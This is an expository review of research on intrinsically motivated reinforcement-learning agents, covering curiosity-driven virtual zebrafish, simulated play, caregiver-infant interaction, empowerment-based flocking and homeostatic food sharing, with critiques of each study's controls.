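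McGraw and colleagues suspect that the virtual preference was stronger because curiosity was the only motive. Real fish have other needs, such as eating and regulating their temperature. To illustrate how large this effect could be with invented numbers, suppose a fish beside the familiar group has a 1 per cent chance each second of leaving for the other group, and a fish beside the unfamiliar group has a 9 per cent chance. In the long run, the fish will spend 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent, of its time with the familiar group. If other needs add 10 percentage points to both chances, the figure falls to 19/(19 + 11), or 63 per cent. The fish is still eight percentage points more likely to leave the unfamiliar group, but its preference now looks much like that of a real zebrafish. Giving virtual fish a second need, such as hunger, and placing food at both ends of the tank would test this explanation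 directly.

The 2023 conference version of this experiment, which used only the ICM, gives more detail about individual virtual fish. McGraw and colleagues found that the fish spent an average of 85.9 per cent of their time with the familiar colour, but no fish was near that average. Five of the eight spent more than 90 per cent of their time with the familiar group, and the other three spent between 55 and 63 per cent. Those three were closer to the average real zebrafish than the other five were.

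All eight fish had the same network design and the same kind of cup, but different random starting weights and different experiences during training. The researchers suspect that events within the group gave each fish different opportunities to learn, and they describe the outcome as differences in personality. The starting weights alone might explain these differences. Rearing several fish with identical starting weights but different companions would separate the two explanations.

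The paper reports a p-value below 0.00001 for the group's preference, but its test statistic, 5.27 from eight fish, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. That is still good evidence of a preference, but the fish grew up in only two cups, and fish that learn together are not independent of one another. The results for individual fish are more certain but narrower, since a thousand trials can establish that one fish has a slight preference without showing much about other fish.

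In a further test, all eight fish started in the middle of one tank and swam freely. In both versions of the study, they separated by colour. Unlike in the choice test, the other fish could move towards or away from the fish that was choosing. The separation depends on each fish having grown up with its own colour, so that its preferred companions also preferred it. A blue fish reared among orange ones would presumably pursue fish that took no interest in it.

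### Rearing alone and weakening curiosity

McGraw and colleagues then reared fish separately, so that they saw the same surroundings but no companions. These fish showed little or no preference for either colour, and they did not separate by colour when put together. Real zebrafish reared alone also have no preference between striped and unstriped fish, according to the review *Learning and memory in zebrafish larvae*.

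This control shows that the colour preference needs social experience, which is unsurprising because neither colour is familiar to a fish that has never seen another fish. The choice test also cannot distinguish a fish that ignores company from one that is equally attracted to both groups. Offering isolated fish a choice between one group and an empty end of the tank would show whether they seek company.

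For the second control, the researchers reduced the curiosity reward from 1.0 to 0.001 and changed nothing else. The main paper reports weaker evidence for social preferences in these fish, while the supplement reports "little to no evidence" of grouping in the choice test. The weaker grouping may only reflect how PPO handles tiny rewards. A better control would instead give the fish an equally strong reward unrelated to companions, such as one for covering new ground. If they still grouped, the grouping would not depend on curiosity.

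### Checking the fish for built-in structure

The seven places where structure can enter an experiment provide a way to check these results. The table covers the 2024 study.

| Place | What the researchers supplied | What they checked | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Curiosity alone, in four forms | A reward a thousand times weaker | An equally strong reward unrelated to companions |
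| Senses | One forward camera with a 160-degree view | Plain and detailed backgrounds | An eye on each side of the head |
| Body and action set | Solid bodies on a flat plane, with six possible actions | Versions saved from early to late training | A body that can also swim up and down |
| World | A small tank where nothing moves except fish | Shuffled recordings of pairs; an ocean scene | Other moving objects |
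| Companions | Fish that learn at the same time from the same reward | Fish reared alone | Companions that never approach |
| Training schedule | A falling learning rate, then frozen weights | Grouping at 20 points in training | Colour preference at earlier points |
| Choice of measure | Distance, turns towards still images, time near a group | Several measures of the same behaviour | More than eight fish in the colour test |

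The most serious gap is the lack of other moving objects. In the white tank, only another fish could be the least predictable thing in view. The ocean's drifting particles partly address this, but they are small and spread throughout the scene. A single object that moved around the tank as unpredictably as a fish would be a much harder test.

The camera and the actions, which the table lists separately, also interact. In the first experiment, a fish could not stop or see behind itself, so it could not keep a moving companion in view for long without swimming after it. Rewarding the fish for watching in effect rewarded it for following. This can't fully explain the grouping, because the fish in the later experiments also grouped, even though they could stay still and watch. But it may have contributed to the high values of *p*, and it would help explain why the fish lined up front to back.

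The choice test controls the influence of companions better than the free-swimming tests do. In the 2023 version, McGraw and colleagues had the fish on each side make swimming movements without leaving their places, so they could not influence the fish being tested by approaching it. Live zebrafish behind a transparent wall might swim towards a familiar-looking fish as it approaches, and so encourage it to stay.

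Frozen weights fit a preference that lasts from youth to adulthood, but some of a zebrafish's social behaviour continues to adjust. Harvard MCB's *How Experience Shapes the Social Brain* describes experiments in which Roy Harpaz, Florian Engert and colleagues kept larval zebrafish in crowded or sparse conditions for between tens of minutes and an hour. Fish from crowded conditions later swam closer to new neighbours, and those from sparse conditions stayed farther away. The effect lasted for hours, and the fish gradually adapted to their new surroundings. Using virtual reality, the researchers traced the effect to looming, the way an approaching object grows in the fish's view. To adapt like this, a virtual fish with fixed weights would need some internal state that changes over minutes.

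### What a sufficient mechanism leaves open

McGraw and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their study. The virtual fish had few actions, because learning algorithms perform poorly with bodies that can move in many ways. The virtual fish also had only one motive, whereas real animals have many. Finally, the experiments show that reinforcement learning and curiosity are sufficient for social behaviour, but other learning algorithms might produce it too.

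The researchers nevertheless speculate that once animals had general ways of learning, social behaviour would have followed early in life, so a separate mechanism for it did not need to evolve. Evidence that general learning can produce social behaviour supports the claim that a separate mechanism was not needed in principle. Finding out whether zebrafish have one anyway would require studying zebrafish.

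Larsch and Baier (2018), in *Biological Motion as an Innate Perceptual Mechanism Driving Social Affiliation*, projected black dots onto a screen for young zebrafish. The fish swam along with the dots for hours, as long as the dots moved in short bursts like zebrafish. The dots did not need the shape or markings of a fish. As the fish grew, they came to prefer dots that moved like fish of their own size, even if they had been raised in isolation.

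Kappel, Förster and colleagues (2022), in *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit*, traced this attraction to a pathway in the brain. Some neurons in the dorsal thalamus, a relay region for the senses, responded most to dots that moved in bursts about 1.2 times a second, close to a young zebrafish's swimming rate of about 1.25. Larvae had these neurons at seven days old, about a week before zebrafish start to shoal, and larvae kept away from other fish developed them too. When the researchers destroyed this region, or the visual area that feeds it, fish were less attracted to others but still avoided getting too close.

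A fish raised in isolation has no experience of other fish, but its own swimming still makes the scene move in bursts, and the neurons could in principle have acquired their tuning from that motion. This seems unlikely, because Kappel and colleagues found that the neurons did not respond when the whole scene moved, as it does when a fish swims.

The virtual fish appear to have learned to recognise companions by how they look, whereas young zebrafish will follow a plain dot if it moves correctly. Movement mattered during the virtual fish's training, since a companion that never moved would soon have stopped generating curiosity reward. But in the turning tests, they turned towards still images of fish. Showing the virtual fish the same dots would make the comparison exact. They might well ignore the dots, because nothing in their tank had looked like a black dot.

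Colour preferences fit the curiosity model better. Real zebrafish learn which markings to prefer, and no known circuit sets this preference in advance. A zebrafish could start with an unlearned attraction to anything that moves like a fish, which would keep it near its companions long enough to learn what they look like. The virtual fish had to learn both the attraction and the markings from curiosity. A young zebrafish that had to learn the value of company by trial and error might meet a predator first, which could be why an unlearned attraction evolved even though general learning can produce the same behaviour.

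## Play and exploration in agents rewarded only by curiosity

In a bare tank, only other fish could keep surprising a virtual fish. A curious agent has more to do if it can push objects, signal to a caregiver or control a complicated body. Several groups have each trained a single agent under such conditions without a task, and have described its behaviour as play or exploration.

### From its own motion to two objects

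Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, put a spherical agent with a forward-facing camera in a square room ten metres across, along with one or two blue objects such as cones and cylinders. The agent had no hands, but it could push or twist an object when it was in a "play state", which the researchers define as having an object in view and within two metres.

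Two networks learn at the same time and work against each other. In the more successful version, the world model predicts which action the agent has just taken, like the inverse model in the ICM. The ICM uses this prediction only to shape its features, but here the agent seeks out situations in which the prediction is wrong. The second network, the self-model, takes the current view and a proposed action and predicts how large the world model's errors will be over the next several steps.

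To choose an action, the agent generates 1,000 random candidates and adds up the world-model errors that the self-model predicts for each. It then picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(βσ), where σ is the candidate's total and β sets how strongly the agent favours high totals. With β at 1, an action with a total of 3 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a total of 2. The self-model therefore leads the agent to whatever the world model predicts worst, and the world model improves by training on the results.

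At first the agent mostly moved about and rarely touched anything. The world model's error fell as it learned how the agent's own movements change the view. The error then rose again because the agent had begun to seek out objects, whose movements are harder to work out, and not because training had gone wrong, as such a rise would usually mean. Eventually the agent was playing with an object in about 60 per cent of frames.

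With two objects, the agent reached a further stage in which it gathered both within reach, and the error rose again. This happened only when the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a shorter companion paper by Haber and colleagues, reports that with a horizon of 20 steps the agent played with one object but not with two together. This is probably because bringing two objects together takes many moves that produce little extra error until the end. When the researchers halved the room's dimensions and the agent's top speed, an agent with a single object went through the same stages about four times as fast.

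Two design choices made objects attractive from the start. The first is how many numbers the world model has to predict. The agent's own motion takes two, and each object in play adds six more for the forces and torques applied to it. In the companion paper, forces that act on nothing count as zero, which is easy to predict. Objects therefore make prediction harder by construction, and two objects make it harder than one.

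The other choice concerns the self-model, which predicts only whether the error will exceed certain cut-offs. The one-object experiments used a single cut-off, which Haber and colleagues describe as "tuned for object attention". For part of early training, almost all the errors from playing with an object were above this cut-off and almost all the errors from the agent's own motion were below it, so seeking errors above the cut-off was nearly the same as seeking objects. The agent still had to learn how to find an object, approach it and keep it in view. Testing a self-model that predicts errors on a fine scale, chosen without regard to objects, would show whether the stages depend on this tuning.

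### What the play taught

Haber and colleagues then tested whether the agent's networks had learned anything useful for other tasks. They fitted linear models to the networks' internal features to detect whether an object was present, locate it in the image and identify which of 16 shapes it was. Guessing would identify the shape about 6 per cent of the time. The table gives results for agents trained with one object.

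| Agent | Frames with an object in play | Error in detecting an object | Error in locating it | Correct shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions, learned features | 0.4% | 0.92% | 5.9 pixels | 12.3% |
| Curious actions, fixed random features in the world model | 47.9% | 3.0% | 10.1 pixels | 22.0% |
| Curious actions, learned features | 61.1% | 0.92% | 4.4 pixels | 28.5% |

Curiosity helped the agent locate and recognise objects but not detect them. Training with two objects and the 40-step horizon raised recognition to 39.7 per cent. The second row shows that an agent can learn to seek objects even if its world model has poor vision. However, the model's features are then much less useful for locating them.

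These results don't show that the agent chose especially informative interactions. It had an object in play about 150 times as often as the randomly acting agent, and seeing more objects might be enough to explain the difference. Repeatedly placing a randomly acting agent next to an object would make the comparison fairer.

"Play" is also a loose label for a state that only requires the agent to be within two metres of a visible cone. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) draws four signs of play from research on animals and people: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity pursued for its own sake. The play state measures none of these, but it has the advantage that a program can count it in every frame.

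Haber's agents gathered objects but built nothing with them. In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) got agents to build towers by combining a reward for uncertainty with one for orderly arrangements, which favours towers without specifying them. The rewards in *Baby Sophia* (2025) specify more of the outcome. Its simulated infant learns to touch its own body and watch its hands. The paper credits this to purely curiosity-based signals, although they specifically reward new touches across the body and following the hands with the eyes.

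### A caregiver that responds to pointing

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) placed a virtual infant with two jointed arms in a room with a caregiver and two balls. The infant receives the position, orientation and velocity of anything within its 120-degree field of view, but no images. It can turn, move, rotate an arm joint or do nothing.

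The caregiver follows a fixed script and does not learn. It first watches the infant and waits for it to point, which means facing something with an arm straight out for half a second. If the infant points at the caregiver, the caregiver moves behind it, waits for it to look round and then moves again. If the infant points at the pink ball, the caregiver rolls it over, and if it points at the green one, the caregiver throws it around the room. If the infant never points, the caregiver keeps watching until the episode ends.

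Doyle and colleagues compared five curiosity rewards, with three training runs of 20 million steps for each. Two of the rewards measured learning progress. One compared the world model with a version from a fixed number of steps earlier, and the other with a running average of earlier versions. The table shows how often the infant started each game. The last column shows how evenly it used the room, where 100 is perfectly even.

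| Reward | Hide-and-seek | Rolling | Throwing | Any game | Use of the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30% | 9% | 0% | 39% | 5 |
| Prediction error | 7% | 64% | 2% | 73% | 45 |
| Disagreement | 38% | 35% | 14% | 87% | 93 |
| RND | 15% | 53% | 23% | 91% | 87 |
| Learning progress, fixed lag | 23% | 14% | 4% | 42% | 40 |
| Learning progress, running average | 7% | 3% | 4% | 14% | 38 |

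An infant that acts at random starts a game in 39 per cent of episodes, so pointing by accident is common. Disagreement and RND more than doubled that rate. One version of learning progress barely beat random actions, and the other did much worse. This is surprising because Kim and colleagues had found learning progress the best reward for drawing attention to lifelike movement. The results may differ because Kim's agent could only turn and look, whereas this infant had to discover a gesture before anything interesting happened.

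Simulated infants rewarded for prediction error mostly chose the rolling game and spent their time there batting the ball from arm to arm. Their world model never learned to predict the ball well, so they kept receiving reward, much like a curiosity-driven agent watching random noise on a television. In a short video, this behaviour might look like a child absorbed in a toy.

The researchers also tested each world model on the experiences of other agents. Models trained with disagreement or RND predicted those experiences better than models trained with random actions, prediction error or the running-average version of learning progress. The fixed-lag version of learning progress also did well, even though its infants started few games, so a good world model doesn't seem to require frequent play with the caregiver.

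A second experiment used disagreement as the reward and varied how often the caregiver responded, from 1 per cent of episodes to 99 per cent. Infants with attentive caregivers became better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in the difficult situations that such caregivers create, and only slightly worse in the quieter situations typical of inattentive caregivers. Infants whose caregivers rarely responded concentrated on their own bodies instead.

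An attentive caregiver also moves more and sets more balls in motion, so the benefit could come from the extra movement rather than the responsiveness. Researchers could separate the two by replaying a caregiver's movements from another infant's session. The infant would then see as much activity, but none of it would depend on its own actions.

The caregiver's script provides nearly all the structure of the social exchange, including hiding, returning the ball and waiting for a glance. The infant contributes a gesture and some looking, which it learns to repeat because they lead to things it cannot yet predict. Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise without a social reward or a special module, which is reasonable for the infant's part in the exchange. But a machine that launched balls whenever someone held out an arm might teach the infant the same gesture,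 and few people would call that social. This would be easy to test by replacing the caregiver with such a machine.

### Behaviours that appear and vanish

Infants trained with disagreement changed their favourite games over time. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) focused on such changes in *Is Curiosity All You Need?* They trained a simulated robot arm and a small simulated humanoid for 100,000 episodes each, with prediction error as the only reward. The arm has a three-fingered gripper and works in a sloping-walled bin containing two cubes. The humanoid has 20 joints.

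| Episodes, roughly | Arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 | Pushes both cubes about | Learns to stay upright, then stumbles back and forth |
| 15,000 to 30,000 | Prefers the red cube and learns to lift it | Still takes small steps, then starts swinging its arms |
| 40,000 | Carries cubes over long distances | Balances on one foot and learns to sit down |
| 55,000 to 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Walks again, with quick turns and backward leaps |
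| Last 20,000 to 30,000 | Moves both cubes at once | Returns to balancing, adding knee bends and stretches |

Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting became common because it added a new quantity to predict, the height of the cube. As the world model learns how a lifted cube behaves, the reward for lifting shrinks and another behaviour becomes more rewarding. The old behaviour then tends to disappear because a single network holds the whole policy, and learning a new behaviour overwrites weights the old one depended on, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

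The behaviours still lasted for thousands of episodes, perhaps partly because the system learns from a large store of past experience without recalculating all the old rewards. The policy therefore follows a mixture of recent rewards, and a behaviour can continue for a while after it stops being surprising.

The arm would therefore lift cubes if its training stopped at 25,000 episodes, but balance them if it stopped at 70,000. The preferences of the virtual chicks and fish may also have gone through phases that nobody tested.

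The humanoid stays upright largely because of the set-up. The simulator ends an episode early if the robot tilts more than 15 degrees, and the curiosity reward is never negative, so a longer episode can only add to the total. The robot can earn at most 1 per step, so one that falls after 20 steps collects at most 20, while one that stays up for all 200 steps and earns only 0.2 per step collects 40. Burda and colleagues had removed this kind of hint from their video games. The tilt limit doesn't explain why the robot stood on one foot or swung its arms.

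Groth and colleagues saved a snapshot of each policy every 100 episodes, so they could recover behaviours that later vanished. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it draw on five frozen snapshots while it explored. Snapshots from episodes 10,000 to 30,000 helped about as much as hand-designed extra rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

The researchers picked these snapshots at random within each period, so they were not relying on a few unusually good ones. The result is good evidence that curiosity had produced usable skills rather than movements that only looked purposeful. But it covers only one task, and the arm had already begun to lift cubes during that period. It provides little evidence about whether balancing a cube on its corner would be useful for anything else.

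### Curiosity in realistic buildings

These experiments used simple rooms or gave the agent exact positions instead of images. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) studies a curious agent that explores photorealistic interiors with a camera. The agent is a simulated drone, trained in 800 scanned scenes, that can fly forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees either way or pause. When its reward came from the ICM, it ended up spinning on the spot or getting stuck against parts of the building.

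They attribute the collapse to two kinds of forgetting. The ICM's forward model learns gradually throughout training and keeps no record of the building the drone is in. If the drone looks into a kitchen, turns away and turns back, the kitchen can be as surprising as before, so going in circles keeps earning reward. Similarly, a policy with little or no memory cannot tell whether the drone has already been somewhere.

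The researchers gave the world model a persistent memory by replacing the forward model with a three-dimensional reconstruction that grows as the drone flies. Each new image adds small coloured blobs to the reconstruction, positioned using the camera's location and a depth measurement. The program uses these blobs to draw the predicted view from the drone's next position. If the real view differs enough from the prediction, the drone gets a reward of 0.5, and otherwise a tiny penalty. Once the reconstruction includes a room, looking at it again earns the drone little reward.

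The policy has its own episodic memory of the images and actions so far in the current episode, which it can use to head for somewhere new. Early in training, the researchers replaced up to a fifth of its actions with random ones. This helped the drone get through familiar rooms, where it gets no reward, and reach unexplored ones.

The drone only wandered locally when its reconstruction memory was limited to the last 64 images. It also explored less when its policy's memory was limited to the last 1, 4 or 16 images.

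After 1,024 steps in unfamiliar buildings, the full system had seen 74.9 per cent of the reachable surfaces. The best comparison system, which used a map and a depth sensor, had seen 74.6 per cent, and the best one without a depth sensor 68.9 per cent. The drone needed depth and exact positions during training, but only ordinary images afterwards.

In a building where nothing moves, a reward based on a lasting reconstruction is close to a reward for seeing new surfaces, so exploration is largely built in. The drone still had to learn how to explore. The researchers say that it sought out doorways, followed corridors and returned to junctions, although none of these habits was rewarded directly. They observed the habits but did not count them.

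The reconstruction assumes a static scene, so the study cannot show how such an agent would treat a companion. The agent would probably keep getting reward from a moving companion, because the reconstruction would be wrong each time the companion moved. If so, the agent might follow companions even if it had a memory that kept it from circling an empty room.

### Which clips people see

DeepMind's web page on the study by Groth and colleagues highlights the arm balancing cubes on their edges and the humanoid standing on one foot and catching itself after leaping backwards. The researchers measured reaching, lifting and walking throughout training, but identified the more striking behaviours by watching the agents. The published timelines for the arm and the humanoid each come from a single random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices.

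A long run gives researchers many clips to choose from. The arm's 100,000 episodes last 20 seconds each, which makes about 23 days of simulated movement, or 200,000 ten-second clips. If an accident looked like deliberate balancing in only one clip in 10,000, there would still be 20 convincing clips. Groth and colleagues say that diverse behaviours emerged consistently and lasted for extended periods, which makes accidents a less likely explanation, but a viewer cannot check this from a clip.

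Research on ape language had a similar problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) says collaborators accused Francine Patterson, who taught signs to the gorilla Koko, of choosing favourable anecdotes for the media. Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would learn language, but he documented every interaction and analysed the signs statistically. His negative results led funders to withdraw from the field.

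Researchers need several complete runs, as well as complete records of each one. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports training 512 agents that differed only in their random seed. A few behaved very differently from the rest, including one that did worse than random actions on some tests. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), researchers usually train only three to ten agents per task. If a behaviour develops in one run in ten, there is a 41 per cent chance that it will appear at least once in five runs. A team could easily miss the behaviour, or see it and wrongly assume it is typical.

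Haber and Doyle were less exposed to this problem because they counted play states or games throughout training. Such counts are reliable but miss any behaviour the researchers didn't define beforehand. Software can search more widely. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program that automatically groups recorded movements. For one simulated runner, it separated slow walking, fast running and stumbles, though people still have to decide what each group means.

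Cloos and colleagues left 13 copies of a language-model agent on a simulated island for 30 hours each, then labelled the entire runs using a fixed list of activities. The results include an agent that never climbed a platform as well as agents that built towers and invented sports. The study provides little evidence about curiosity rewards, because the agents received none and their instructions described them as naturally curious and easily bored. The researchers also drew up the list after watching recorded runs, and they used a language model to do the labelling. Still, labelling entire runs makes it much harder to overlook a dull one.

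Groth and colleagues could do something similar with the snapshots they already save. They could train ten arms, film each one at every 10,000th episode, and ask people who don't know the episode number to label the clips using a list written in advance. That would show how many of the arms ever balance a cube on its corner, and for how long.

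## Other inner motives and the social behaviour they do or do not produce

Besides curiosity, researchers have rewarded agents with companions for keeping control over their own future, for keeping their bodies in balance, for changing what their companions do, and for their companions' success. Rewards for control or bodily balance need not refer to other agents, but a reward for influence depends on what others do, and a shared reward depends on how well they do. Less of the agents' social behaviour can be attributed to learning the more the reward itself specifies about other agents.

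### Control over one's own future

An agent's empowerment is the most information that its actions can carry about its own future sensed state. Engineers call such a maximum the capacity of a channel. The agent's actions are like a message sent down a telephone line, and what it senses later is the message that arrives. In symbols,

*E* = max *I*(*Y*; *U*)

where *U* is a sequence of actions, *Y* is what the agent's sensor reads at the end of it, and *I* is the mutual information, or how much knowing one tells you about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions at random.

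Suppose an agent on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. In the open it can reach five squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner two of the moves fail, which leaves three reachable squares and about 1.6 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner even if it has no goal outside it.

Empowerment is more complicated to calculate when there are several agents, because each agent's actions also affect what the others sense. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat those effects as interference. Their program first calculates what would happen if no agent acted and how much a small push by each agent would change every agent's later state. Each agent has a limited amount of effort, which it puts where its actions have the clearest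 effect on its own sensor (a method called water-filling). Because this effort adds noise to the other agents' sensors, the program revises the agents' plans in turn until none can gain by changing its own. Each agent then moves towards the state in which its own empowerment is highest.

When the sensor reads a single quantity, the calculation reduces to

*E* = ½ log₂ (1 + *S*/(*N* + *J*))

where *S* is the strength of the agent's own effect, *N* is the noise in its sensor and *J* is the interference from others. With invented values of 15 for *S* and 1 for *N*, an agent by itself has 2 bits of empowerment. A neighbour that adds interference of 4 cuts this to 1 bit.

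The smallest group that Shah and colleagues studied was a pair of pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent twisted its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together. The upright position is probably attractive because a balanced pendulum is unstable, so a small twist greatly changes where it will be a second later.

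The researchers call these outcomes dominance and cooperation. These words describe the results better than the agents' motives, since neither agent's objective includes the other's position. The researchers also used a generous definition of "upright", which covered any angle within one radian (57 degrees) of vertical. In a further experiment, they built in help by having the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent then got upright even with some torques that had been too weak when each agent maximised its own empowerment.

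The larger group was a flock of 125 agents that followed Vicsek's alignment rule, but each agent could also control how its own heading changed, and it sensed only that heading. Without the added control, the flock lined up and average empowerment fell, because neighbours kept pulling every agent back to the common direction. With it, overall alignment stayed near zero, but the agents organised themselves from random headings into passing filaments and then into two bands travelling in opposite directions.

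Nobody specified two bands, so the pattern is arguably emergent at the level of the group. But it depends on the built-in alignment rule, which is the only way the agents affect one another. Without that rule, each agent would control its heading equally well everywhere, and maximising empowerment would not favour turning either way. A useful control would be a flock whose agents turn at random with the same force. If the two bands still formed, resistance to alignment would be enough to explain them.

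### Why the choice of sensor matters

Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, used a closely related motive that they call future state maximisation. Each agent makes the move that leaves it the greatest number of different things to see, and the agents form aligned flocks.

In the standard version, 50 discs move about an endless plane. At each step a disc can go straight on at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees to either side. It has a ring of 40 sensors, each of which reads 1 if other discs cover more than half of its angle and 0 otherwise. For each disc, the program simulates every sequence of four moves, assuming all the other discs carry straight on. Each first move leads to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 simulated positions. The program counts the different sensor patterns among them and picks the first move with the highest count. With only four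 sensors, for example, a first move that leads to the patterns 1010, 1000, 1000 and 1010 scores two, and one that leads to 1010, 1000, 1100 and 1011 scores four.

The discs stayed together and reached an alignment of about 0.98, within 1 per cent of a typical value for starling flocks, although the objective has no term for alignment or for staying close. Charlesworth and Turner argue that this happens because a disc can reach more different views in the future from an orderly, compact flock than from a disorderly one. Collisions were also 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control, but the set-up encouraged this, because an imagined path stops at a collision and loses every view beyond it. Discs that began too far apart, or with headings too mixed, broke up into separate groups.

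Counting reachable views is almost the same as measuring empowerment. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensed states within reach. The motives are therefore much more alike than the flocks are, and the biggest difference is in what the agents sense. In Charlesworth and Turner's world, agents can see only other discs. A disc far from all the others senses forty zeros whichever way it moves, so it has only one reachable view. This largely builds in cohesion, but it's much less obvious that the discs should also line up.

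If the ring of sensors were replaced with a compass, a disc would sense only its own heading. After any first move, the next three could turn it up to 45 degrees to either side in steps of 15, giving seven possible headings. All five first moves would therefore score seven, so the disc would have no reason to prefer one unless it had to avoid a collision, and nothing would hold the flock together. Whether the discs flock in this model depends on what they can sense.

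In the flock of Shah and colleagues, the agents do have compasses, and neighbours can only get in the way. The researchers say that the choice of sensor matters. The two studies also differ in how the agents move and interact, so testing Shah's flock with a ring of sensors would give a fairer comparison than the published results do.

In the follow-up *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, Turner (2023) replaced the count of different views with their entropy, which also depends on how evenly the imagined paths are spread among them. The resulting behaviour depended on how the agents' bodies could move. Fast agents with moderate turning formed aligned flocks, while other combinations of speed and turning produced disordered or rotating groups. Small errors in the agents' predictions of one another slightly improved alignment. Turner thinks this is because real neighbours don't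 travel perfectly straight, so a slightly noisy prediction is more accurate.

Turner objects to models like Vicsek's because a program that includes an alignment rule can't explain why animals align. The objection is fair, and a motive useful for many purposes is a better starting point. Having many futures within reach could help an animal avoid a predator, for example. But the explanation still needs a particular eye, a particular body and a way of predicting neighbours, and these should be listed as built in.

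None of these agents learns from rewards by trial and error. A program with a built-in model of the world calculates each move from scratch. Charlesworth and Turner did train a neural network, but only to copy 10 million decisions that the full calculation had already made. The results show which behaviour the motive favours, but not that an agent trained with PPO on camera input would learn it.

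Learning can produce aligned groups. *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents that adapt to different foraging environments* (2020) describes agents that learned to find food. Those trained with distant food formed aligned swarms, while those trained with nearby food stayed together without lining up. These agents had a task, and moving in a common direction was presumably a good way to cover a long distance.

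### Hunger, one's own and a partner's

Clark Hull's theory, in which anything that reduces a bodily need acts as a reward, has a modern form called homeostatic reinforcement learning. A drive, *D*, measures how far the agent's internal state is from its ideal, and the reward is proportional to the fall in the drive:

*r*ₜ₊₁ = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked whether agents with this reward would share food. Their agents learn by trial and error, using PPO. The simplest game is inspired by Frans de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey with food let its neighbour have some through a mesh.

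The game has two agents, each with high or low energy. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. Only one agent, the Possessor, can act. If it eats, its own energy becomes high, and if it passes the food, its partner's energy becomes high. The game ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row.

The Possessor's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of about 2.94. When its energy is high, eating keeps it high, while passing carries a 10 per cent risk of a loss of 2.94, or 0.29 on average. When its energy is low, eating gains 2.94 and passing gains nothing. Eating is better in both cases, and seeing the partner's state can't change this because that state has no effect on the Possessor's reward.

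Yoshida and Man then added half the partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

*D* = *D*self + 0.5 *D*partner

The table gives the average fall in drive one step ahead, worked out from the rules of the game.

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Own drive only: eat | Own drive only: pass | Coupled drive: eat | Coupled drive: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0 | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
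| High | Low | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Low | High | 2.94 | 0 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 1.47 |

With the coupled drive, the Possessor does best to feed itself first and then a hungry partner. Even if only the next step counted, passing food would be worthwhile at any weight above 0.1 on the partner's drive. The actual threshold is lower because a partner that gets no food stays hungry.

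The trained agents' behaviour was consistent with the table. Over 20 runs in each condition, Possessors with only their own drive rarely shared, whether or not they could see the partner's energy. Possessors with the coupled drive kept both agents fed. They passed food very often as a precaution when they couldn't see the partner's energy, and mostly when the partner needed it if they could.

The Possessor's failure to share in this game is more a mathematical consequence of the reward than an empirical discovery. The game ends for both agents if the partner starves, but a well-fed Possessor that keeps eating loses no reward when this happens, because its drive would not fall any further. A small reward for every step survived could make it share out of self-interest.

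Two larger worlds were harder tests of the idea. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from the far end of a row of five positions and carry it to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved freely about a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Again, only agents with coupled drives learned to share.

The result in the field is the more surprising of the two, because each agent could benefit from a partner that might later rescue it. That benefit may have been too remote. The chance of an accident was 0.0005 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent's expected future accidents together count for only about 5 per cent as much as one happening now. The agent would also benefit only if its partner learned to rescue it.

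An earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), concludes that helpful behaviour needs a motive beyond each individual's own homeostasis. This is true of the food-sharing game, where the partner can never repay the Possessor, but it's too strong as a general claim. If accidents were common and agents learned to return favours, selfish agents might learn to share.

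The agents did learn how to help. In a final set of experiments, the Possessor could no longer observe its partner's energy directly. It saw only an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from the partner's internal state. Both agents had the same network, so the Possessor could train a decoder on its own expressions and apply it to its partner's. In the row of five positions, the pair survived for about 2,800 steps on average when the Possessor had the coupled drive, used the decoded energy as an input and trained its decoder. Without the training, the pair survived for about 1,200. Agents that could read expressions but had no coupled drive survived for about 340.

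Even the untrained decoder, which produced meaningless numbers, helped coupled agents last much longer than uncoupled ones. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and don't fully understand it. A random function of the partner's expression may still change when the partner eats, so the Possessor may sometimes be rewarded by chance for feeding it.

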